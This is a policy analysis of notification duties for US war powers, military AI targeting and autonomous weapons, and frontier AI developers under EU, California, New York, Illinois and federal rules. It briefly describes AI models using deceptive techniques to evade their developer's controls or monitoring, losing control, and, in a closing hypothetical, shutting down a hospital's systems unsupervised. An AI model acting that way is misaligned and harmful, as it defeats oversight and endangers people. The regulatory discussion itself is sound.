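A week is easier to measure than "hostilities". But the draft excluded covert operations, limited reprisals against terrorists and acts "to prevent criminal activity abroad", and the last exclusion might have covered the 2025 boat strikes. The draft had no automatic end date or funding cutoff. The commission seems to have accepted that presidents would ignore a deadline and settled for getting Congress to vote.

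The National Security Powers Act, which Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced in 2021, would keep the deadline and try to make it effective. It defines hostilities by the use of lethal or potentially lethal force, even if remote or intermittent, which would rule out the main arguments about Somalia, Libya and the boat strikes. A similar House bill from Representative Jim McGovern would also make it easier to bring a case before a judge, though no statute can waive the Constitution's standing requirement.

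| | Definition of the trigger | Clock | Automatic loss of funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution (1973) | "Hostilities", undefined | 60 days, plus up to 30 | No |
| National War Powers Commission (2008) | Combat lasting or expected to last over a week, with exclusions | A vote within 30 days, but no end date | No |
| National Security Powers Act (2021) | Lethal or potentially lethal force, including remote or intermittent force | 20 days for defensive action | Yes |

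Under both bills, money for unauthorised operations stops without a further vote. A president who wanted to continue would need a majority to approve, whereas now his opponents need two-thirds to stop him. Just Security adds that officials who kept spending would violate the Antideficiency Act. But in the Bergdahl case, auditors found such a violation and nothing followed. Still, many people have to sign for the money in a long war, and some may refuse if the law is clear. Congress ended the bombing of Cambodia in 1973 by cutting off funds.

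The Senate bill also requires a fuller report within seven days, unless the president certifies that the forces have withdrawn and that he does not intend to send them back. Trump would have had difficulty certifying this during the 2026 ceasefire, because the navy was still blockading Iran. Under the bill, the president still decides first whether an operation is defensive and when it began, so the original problem remains.

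Even twenty days may be longer than necessary. Just Security reviewed nearly 40 reports of hostilities that presidents had justified as rescues, protection of Americans or responses to threats, and found that 30 of the operations ended within two days. Congress declared war the day after Pearl Harbor and authorised force three days after the September 11 attacks. A limit of under a week would therefore rarely interrupt a real defence of the country, though it might force Congress to vote before it knew much.

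Smaller changes have also been proposed. A House bill from April 2026 would create priority procedures for joint resolutions, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8435* (2026). These procedures could fill the gap left in 1983. Executive Functions' *A Different Way for Congress to Confront the President on War Powers* suggests a joint resolution stating how Congress understands the constitutional limits on presidential war-making, since amending the War Powers Resolution would be much harder. The joint resolution could answer claims that Congress has acquiesced, but it would face the same veto if it needs the president's signature.

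Any of these bills would too, unless its supporters attach it to money or authority that the president wants. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand was trying this in November with an amendment to stop spending on offensive operations in Iran, tied to an 11 December funding deadline. Tillis and Hawley, who had just voted against the war powers resolution, indicated they might act through funding instead. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont warned that the president could move money around within the Pentagon, and that stopping the war might take a lawsuit.

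## Do existing notification laws cover military AI?

No American law clearly requires the president to tell Congress that the military has used AI in an operation. The War Powers Resolution requires reports on what the armed forces do, regardless of the tools they use. Since 2023 Congress has also required reports on autonomous weapons, but these requirements don't cover most of the software that helps people choose targets.

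### Force without soldiers

In *Future War and the War Powers Resolution* (2014), the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argued that new weapons would make the Resolution's reporting rules useless. In his account, Congress wrote those rules for people fighting each other on a limited battlefield. Drones, cyber tools and autonomous weapons put more distance and time between the person who authorises an attack and the harm it does. A president's lawyers could therefore conclude that no "armed forces" had gone anywhere and no "hostilities" had occurred, so the president did not have to report anything.

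Laura Dickinson (2018) argues in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* that if few Americans die, fighting does a president less political harm, and his lawyers can more plausibly deny that there is a war or hostilities. Private contractors add to this effect by doing work that troops would otherwise do, which lowers the official casualty count. One of her examples is Kosovo, where the United States had no combat casualties. But Kosovo supports only the political part of her argument, since OLC defended that campaign without denying that there were hostilities. Libya fits the legal part better, because Koh relied on the absence of American casualties.

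The Resolution's text offers little support for a president who argues that a drone is not part of the armed forces. Section 4(a)(2) exempts forces that enter a country only for purposes such as repair. Since repair applies to equipment, "armed forces" must include ships and aircraft. Section 8(c) also refers to "members" of the armed forces when it means people. Drones also require large crews. By Dickinson's figures, keeping a Predator or Reaper on patrol for 24 hours can take up to 350 people, though many of them are contractors.

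Presidents have not pressed this argument either. Clinton reported the 1998 cruise missile strikes, and Trump reported the first boat strike. So far, Jensen's prediction has been wrong about these initial reports but right about the 60-day limit. Trump's lawyers avoided that limit by arguing that the Americans were out of their targets' reach.

So an "introduction" does not require a service member to be present. A president who sends an armed drone across a border introduces forces into foreign airspace while equipped for combat, even if the pilot is in Nevada. The president must report this to Congress under section 4(a)(2), though that report does not start a deadline. Section 4(a)(2) does not apply over international waters, where the duty to report depends on whether the operation counts as "hostilities".

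Autonomous weapons make it harder to say when the duty to report begins. Suppose the navy anchors unmanned boats in a strait and programs them to fire on any fast craft that comes close. Six weeks later one of them fires, with no sailor present and nobody having decided that day to attack. OLC wrote in 1980 that introducing forces seemed to require "an active decision", so executive lawyers could argue that nobody had introduced forces. The better reading is that the navy made an active decision when it placed armed boats where they would probably fire, and that a report on imminent hostilities was due within 48 hours of placing them. But the Biden administration did not accept similar reasoning about warships in the Red Sea.

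Jensen proposed extending the Resolution to the armed forces' "personnel, supplies or capabilities", and to violations of another nation's sovereignty as well as hostilities. This would clearly cover a drone or a cyber operation inside another country. It could also require a report on every spy drone that crosses a border, which is probably more reports than Congress wants. It would do little about the boat strikes, because they took place in international waters. The definition of hostilities in the National Security Powers Act addresses those strikes more directly.

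### Directive 3000.09 and the duties built on it

The Defense Department has its own rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The directive defines them as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023), and does not ban them. Before the 2023 update, the directive did not contain the phrase "human in the loop" and exempted cyber weapons, according to the think tank CSIS in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the update left the core of the directive unchanged.

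Senior officials must review a weapon covered by the directive before an office can develop it, unless an exemption applies. The reviewers include the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and DefenseScoop (2024) reports that senior officials must approve the weapon again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

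The Pentagon once said it had not required any weapon to go through the review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or officials had granted waivers. In late 2024 the Pentagon was still saying little publicly about which systems it had reviewed.

Congress has since created three duties to notify the defence committees, each in an annual defence act.

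| Provision | What starts the duty | When notice is due |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 act, section 251 | The Pentagon changes the directive | Within 30 days |
| 2025 act, section 1066 | A fixed date each year | By 31 December 2025, then annually |
| 2026 act, section 1061 | The Pentagon issues a waiver under the directive | Within 30 days |

The annual report under section 1066 covers the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the summary in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The waiver notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* shows that the duty also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot end it by issuing a replacement policy under a new number.

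A waiver is a good trigger in one respect, because someone has to issue it and officials can hardly claim not to know that the duty has begun. But the duty applies only where the directive requires a review. If the Pentagon narrows the definition of an autonomous weapon, or drops the review for some kinds of weapon, the excluded weapons need no waiver and Congress receives no waiver notice. The 2024 act would still require the Pentagon to report the rule change, but Congress might have to wait for the annual report to learn which weapons had avoided review as a result.

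The Pentagon may already have made such a change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. If it did, it had to notify the defence committees by 3 October. The memorandum also directs agencies to speed up AI adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It requires several reports and reviews, but the named recipients are all executive branch officials, not members of Congress.

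A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. His question covered autonomous weapons and "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He asked for answers within two weeks, but the secretary does not have to reply to a letter from one senator.

The largest omission, which Gallego's question points to, is software that proposes targets to a person. It does not "engage" those targets, so it falls outside the definition even if the person accepts nearly everything it proposes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore argues that the software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but lawmakers would have to distinguish targeting software from ordinary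 mapping or intelligence software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a smaller update and attributes part of the problem to disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

General-purpose AI models are even further from the definition, because a company sells the same model for writing emails and for analysing intelligence. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Pentagon policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for rejecting contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. None of the three duties would have required the Pentagon to tell Congress about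 those contract terms. The 2026 act provides for a framework to assess AI models, as LawAI notes, but an assessment inside the Pentagon does not notify Congress that the military is using a model in combat.

### Whether any law required notice in Venezuela and Iran

American forces used AI targeting tools to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. They had also used AI to plan the January raid that captured Maduro.

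The law required notice of the operations themselves. Trump reported the Iran war under the War Powers Resolution, and the capture of a particular person falls under the 48-hour rule in section 130f. But a president does not have to explain in a war powers report how the military picked its targets.

The duties on autonomous weapons probably did not apply either. If people approved the targets that the software proposed, it was not an autonomous weapon under the directive and needed no waiver. A weapon that chose its own targets over Iran would belong in the annual report, but the tools reportedly helped with targeting and planning. If an intelligence agency ran the software, the general duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" might have covered it. Whether a notification duty applied may therefore depend on which agency operated the tool, as it does for covert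 action.

The speed of AI targeting is new, and it may justify notifying Congress even though no one expects a report on older targeting tools such as radar. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That figure does not prove that people approved the strikes carelessly, since many teams can work at once and planners had probably chosen some of the targets long before. But it gives members of Congress a reason to ask how long each review took, and they can ask only if they know that the military is using the software.

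### The proposals of 2026

Several senators tried to fill these gaps in 2026. The table compares the main proposals, based on accounts from Responsible Statecraft, the Arms Control Association and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced their proposal on 8 June, and two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee included most of it in its draft of the 2027 defence act.

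| | Trigger | Who approves | Notice | Waiver or exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand bill | A "high-consequence" use of AI, such as lethal targeting, cyber operations or nuclear command | Senior Pentagon officials; Congress for fully autonomous weapons | To Congress | Extraordinary circumstances; no limits on defensive, non-lethal or semi-autonomous systems |
| Slotkin bill | Killing with autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | The secretary of defense, by waiver | An explanation of the waiver | "Extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security |
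| Coons-Reed text | Developing or fielding autonomous weapons; incidents involving them | The directive's reviewers | Incidents and details of safety testing | The existing review allows waivers for urgent military need |

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would do the most to address targeting software, because its requirements depend on what the military uses AI for. It would also require the Pentagon to obtain a joint resolution of approval before using a fully autonomous weapon. Congress could therefore block such a weapon by not acting, whereas ending a war usually takes enough votes to override a veto. But officials could avoid needing approval by classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous or defensive. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons too.

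The Coons-Reed text would put the directive's review into law, making it harder for the Pentagon to drop the review by rewriting its own policy. It would also require weapons to record the data and logic used to select targets. It would ban using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not in choosing nuclear targets, which Gillibrand wanted the ban to include. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

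The Senate text includes a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and the House version of the defence act includes an incident-reporting programme. These duties begin only after something has gone wrong and someone inside the Pentagon has recognised it as an incident. They would still produce information that Congress lacks now, especially about weapons that nearly hit the wrong people.

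None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that a Senate motion to end debate on taking up the committee's bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed, and that the bill did not come up again. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint version when Congress returned after Thanksgiving. If they fail, both bills expire on 3 January 2027. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee after that, so his text would have a good chance of returning.

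Without waiting for the bill, the Pentagon set out steps in a memo published on 3 December for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command by the following October, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Slotkin and the Senate committee both took this phrase from Directive 3000.09, which does not clearly define it. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined was a "loophole" likely to make Slotkin's bill meaningless. The fifty-year argument over what "hostilities" means supports his objection. A commander could glance at a screen for ten seconds before approving a strike and call that appropriate, and nobody outside the Pentagon would be able to dispute it.

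A fixed standard also has a drawback, because the suitable level of human involvement varies with the weapon. Dickinson describes ship and base defences that must react to incoming missiles so quickly that an operator has only a moment to accept or override the system's choice. A rule strict enough for an air strike on a house would make those defences useless. The Senate text partly addresses González's point by listing what a system must allow, including supervision, a way to stop it and a switch to manual control. These features can be tested, but they concern the weapon's design, and an operator could have all of them and still approve targets without thinking.

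González also asked what penalty anyone would face for breaking these laws and objected that Gillibrand's bill lets an undersecretary of defense approve "high-consequence" uses. The current undersecretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, is a strong advocate of military AI.

The bills' waivers also drew criticism. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict accepts that national security bills often include waivers, but he would rather make Congress vote before the military uses a system that could kill civilians with little or no human intervention. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association replied that the exceptions in both bills are "very strict", since senior officials would have to give a credible explanation of the extraordinary circumstances. But he conceded that a determined Pentagon would always get past Congress.

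Chappell's argument is stronger. The arms export law also requires a detailed justification for each emergency waiver, yet Rubio issued them repeatedly. An explanation helps Congress only if Congress can act on it. Klare's answer would be stronger if it made each waiver expire after a few weeks unless Congress voted to extend it.

### A signed "AI Determination"

Ashley Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposed a different kind of trigger, modelled on the finding that a president must sign before a covert action. Deeks is a law professor who had been a deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council. Under her plan, the president could not authorise a high-risk AI tool until he had signed an "AI Determination". This document would:

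- describe the tool and name the agencies allowed to use it;
- determine that using it is necessary to promote national security;
- assess that its use would not violate the Constitution or American law;
- conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The president would then have to notify certain committees "within a short period of time" and keep them informed of significant failures and changes in the tool's use. The duty to report changes matters for general-purpose models because an agency could get approval to translate documents with a model and later use it to select targets. If Congress thought requiring the president's signature was too burdensome, Deeks would accept one from the cabinet official whose agency uses the tool.

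She defines high-risk tools as those that pose "a significant risk of loss of life" or whose unauthorised disclosure would carry a reasonably foreseeable risk of serious damage to diplomatic or military relations. Her examples include AI that could start an armed conflict or use force on its own, and AI that leads directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people.

Deeks's definition avoids the worst weakness of the covert action law, the exclusion for "traditional military activities". Because it depends on what a tool could do, moving an operation from the CIA to the military would not remove the duty to notify. The loss-of-life test also seems to cover targeting software of the kind used against Iran, although lawyers could cite her example of AI that uses force "autonomously" to argue that it does not.

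The proposal has other weaknesses. The executive would still decide which risks are "significant" and which damage is "serious", much as planners now rate their own cyber operations. If officials concluded that a tool did not meet those thresholds, the president would not have to sign a determination and Congress would not be notified. A "short period of time" is as open to argument as "timely fashion" was in 1986, though a drafter could easily specify a number of days. Deeks also does not propose cutting off money for tools used without a determination, though a funding cutoff is part of what gives the covert action rule its force.

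The most serious problem is that her law would cover only uses of AI "not otherwise covered by existing reporting statutes", a limit she mentions in passing. She presumably wanted to avoid duplicate reports, but executive lawyers could use the limit as a new exclusion. They could argue that the president had already reported the Iran war under the War Powers Resolution, so the AI used in it was "otherwise covered", even though his report did not have to mention AI. To prevent this, the statute would have to require a determination for the tool regardless of what the president had reported about the operation.

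## What must be notified when a frontier AI system is trained, released or causes an incident?

Laws on frontier AI put the duty to notify on the company that builds a model and place few duties on the government that uses it. As of December 2026, developers have binding duties under the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has only voluntary arrangements, and it keeps the terms of the main one secret. A company can misread the conditions that require notification as easily as a president can, but the EU and state laws allow large companies to be fined for doing so.

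### Counting operations

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if they never released it. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The reports went to the executive branch, not Congress, and covered training plans, protection of the model against theft, and safety test results. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but California and New York have since adopted the 10^26 threshold in their own laws.

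A compute threshold is practical because a developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts. A common estimate multiplies the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations. The same model would need more than 33 trillion tokens to pass 10^26 operations.

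A threshold based on the number of operations used in training leaves less to argue about than the word "hostilities" does, although developers still count the operations themselves. But the number is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a model below the threshold may still be very good at finding security holes. SB 53 allows for this by requiring a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this.

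### The EU's presumption and its two-week notice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 51 presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 52, as quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". A company that plans a large enough training run knows from the start that the model will meet the condition, so the deadline can pass before the model exists.

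The developer can contest the classification by sending "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notification that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The regulator therefore learns about the model even if the developer disputes its classification, whereas a president who doubts that an operation amounts to hostilities can leave section 4(a)(1) out of his report. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the extra duties apply. If the Commission designated the model itself, the developer can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new evidence, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

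The Commission can also designate a model without a notification, and under Article 90 of the *EU AI Act* a scientific panel may alert the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a model meets the conditions. The EU duty therefore relies less on companies to report themselves than the others discussed here. But outsiders can only estimate how much computing a company has used unless the company publishes the figure or the Commission demands it.

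Incidents have their own trigger. Developers of systemic-risk models must "report serious incidents to the Commission", in the words of The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
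- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is broad because it includes harm that a model causes indirectly. Article 55 requires developers to report these incidents "without undue delay", which resembles the "timely fashion" of the American covert action law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets fixed deadlines, but only for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary and is a way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory has to send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in disrupting critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model, ten for a death, and fifteen for other kinds of serious harm. It then has to send updates at least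 every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum of 7 per cent often quoted in the press applies to AI practices that the Act bans.

### California's triggers of release and harm

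SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and other modifications count towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The duty at release depends on the meaning of "deploy", which is to make a frontier model "available to a third party" that can then use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. Neither does use by the developer's own staff, because they are not a third party.

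The developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a model. The basic report gives little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. A "substantially modified" version of a model requires a new report. Large developers help decide when this requirement applies, because their published safety frameworks must describe how they determine that a modification is large enough.

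The duty to report incidents depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four cases:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
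4. A model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

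Only the fourth case can require a report before anyone has come to harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state, even though the theft might be the most dangerous event in the company's history. The legislature chose this limit when it amended the bill, narrowing some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The best reason for the narrower definition is that companies would otherwise flood a small state office with reports of attempted break-ins. That would justify leaving out attempts, but it hardly justifies leaving out a successful theft.

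A developer has 15 days after "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. "Discovering" is a weak trigger for a deadline, because a company whose lawyers are still debating whether an event qualifies can argue that it has not yet discovered an incident.

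Large developers also have to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. This requirement is the only part of the Californian law that gives the state regular information about models before release.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers and sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to report.

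### New York and Illinois

New York's law uses almost the same definitions as SB 53, including the four kinds of incident. The governor signed an earlier version in December 2025 and negotiated amendments that followed in 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred, or after learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

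The second wording is the better trigger because it depends on what the company knew rather than what it concluded. It works like the words "or is required to be submitted" in the War Powers Resolution, which start the 60-day period even if the president files nothing. An attorney general with access to internal messages could show when the company had the facts, regardless of what its lawyers later decided. She could also get a court to consider that evidence, which members of Congress have usually been unable to do.

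New York has also tightened the reporting of internal use. A large developer may request a schedule other than every three months, but the new office in the Department of Financial Services that receives the summaries must approve it. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts. It is almost always clear when this duty applies, but the statement doesn't cover what a model can do. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. For more serious violations, such as failing to report an incident, the maximum penalty is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones.

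Illinois adopted its law, SB 315, in July 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The 72 hours start when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has happened, and the deadline falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A transparency report is due before release, and large developers must send regular summaries on internal use.

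Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent party for a yearly compliance audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to do so. An auditor who reads the incident files could find events that the company had decided not to report. However, the audits and the safety frameworks are not due until January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The technology site Gadget Review, in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, puts the maximum penalty at $3 million per incident.

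Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and thinks they amount to a national standard in practice. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's as "another unique state standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's view is more accurate for the events that trigger notification, because California and New York define deployment and incidents in nearly identical words. The deadlines differ, but a developer can meet all three by notifying within 72 hours.

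A federal law could still displace these state laws. Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* (2026) notes that Trump signed an order on federal preemption of state AI laws in December 2025. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The second exception limits what California might learn about models built for the military.

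### The federal order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, officials were to develop a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", rather than count computing operations, and decide what result makes it a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

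Testing what a model can do is a better guide to danger than counting the operations used to train it. Under the order, the government rather than the company decides whether a model is covered, but participation is voluntary. The order asked officials to design a framework within 60 days through which developers could ask whether a model was covered and then give the government access to it for "up to 30 days". It expressly rules out using the section to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

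Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer, though news reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, with no minimum, access for a single afternoon would comply. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

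The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time. The Next Web reported that the benchmark and the threshold are classified, and that developers learn them only "as appropriate". The framework itself is not classified, but the administration would not publish it. The administration went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement, though much of the industry did not know which models it covered.

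It is reasonable to keep the benchmark secret, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train models for it and might give attackers ideas. The case for keeping the procedure secret seems weaker. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it in *The Many Open Questions*. He called it a "de facto" licensing system despite the order's wording.

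The latest federal step is also voluntary. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Neither date is a deadline for reporting incidents to the government.

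Two federal bills, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, are still proposals, so no developer has to report anything under either.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Measure | Clock | Recipient | Who decides | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | "High-impact capabilities" | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Two weeks | European Commission | Developer, then the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
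| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Death, serious harm or disruption | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Developer, then the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53, release | A developer "deploys" a frontier model | Over 10^26 operations; access for third parties | Before or at release | The public | Developer | $1 million |
| SB 53, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk | The developer's own assessment | Every three months, or another schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Developer | $1 million |
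| SB 53, incident | "Critical safety incident" | Mostly death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in urgent cases | Developer | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, incident | "Critical safety incident" | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 | Department of Financial Services, or another authority in urgent cases | Developer, judged by "reasonable belief" | $1 million, then $3 million |
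| SB 315, incident | Critical safety incident | Modelled on the other two states | 72 hours, or 24 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Developer, with a yearly audit from 2028 | Reportedly $3 million |
| Order of June 2026 | "Covered frontier model" | Classified cyber benchmark | Access for up to 30 days | Federal government | NSA director, if the developer takes part | None |

### One model under all the rules

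Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue starts training the model from the earlier calculation (500 billion parameters and 3 × 10^25 operations) on 1 February 2027. Training takes 90 days at a steady rate. Staff use the model in May and June, and the company releases it in Europe and the United States on 1 July.

Only the EU's two-week notice clearly applies, and its due date depends on how one reads the Act:

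- The company knew from the start that the run would pass 10^25, so the notice is due by 15 February.
- If only the actual crossing counts, the model passes 10^25 after a third of the run, on about 3 March, and the notice is due by 17 March.
- If the Act does not apply before release, the notice is due by 15 July.

The argument for July comes from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu). IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. That is right for a model that is never released. But the words "it becomes known that it will be met" would have little use if the duty always began at release, so February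 is the better reading for a model that the company intends to sell in Europe. A company could still try to delay notification by claiming that it has not decided whether to release the model.

No American law requires the company to report anything during the two months of internal use, and no state requires a transparency report on 1 July. Training the model took only 30 per cent of the operations that would make it a frontier model in California or New York. The company could ask the NSA whether the model is covered, since the federal test does not depend on the number of operations. If it planned to give trusted partners access on 1 June, it could give the government access from 2 May. It is not required to do either.

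Suppose that in August the model, acting without supervision, shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. Under the EU's Code, the company would have to send a first report within two days if the shutdown counts as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and otherwise within ten days because of the death. Under SB 53, the company could choose not to report the incident to California, because developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

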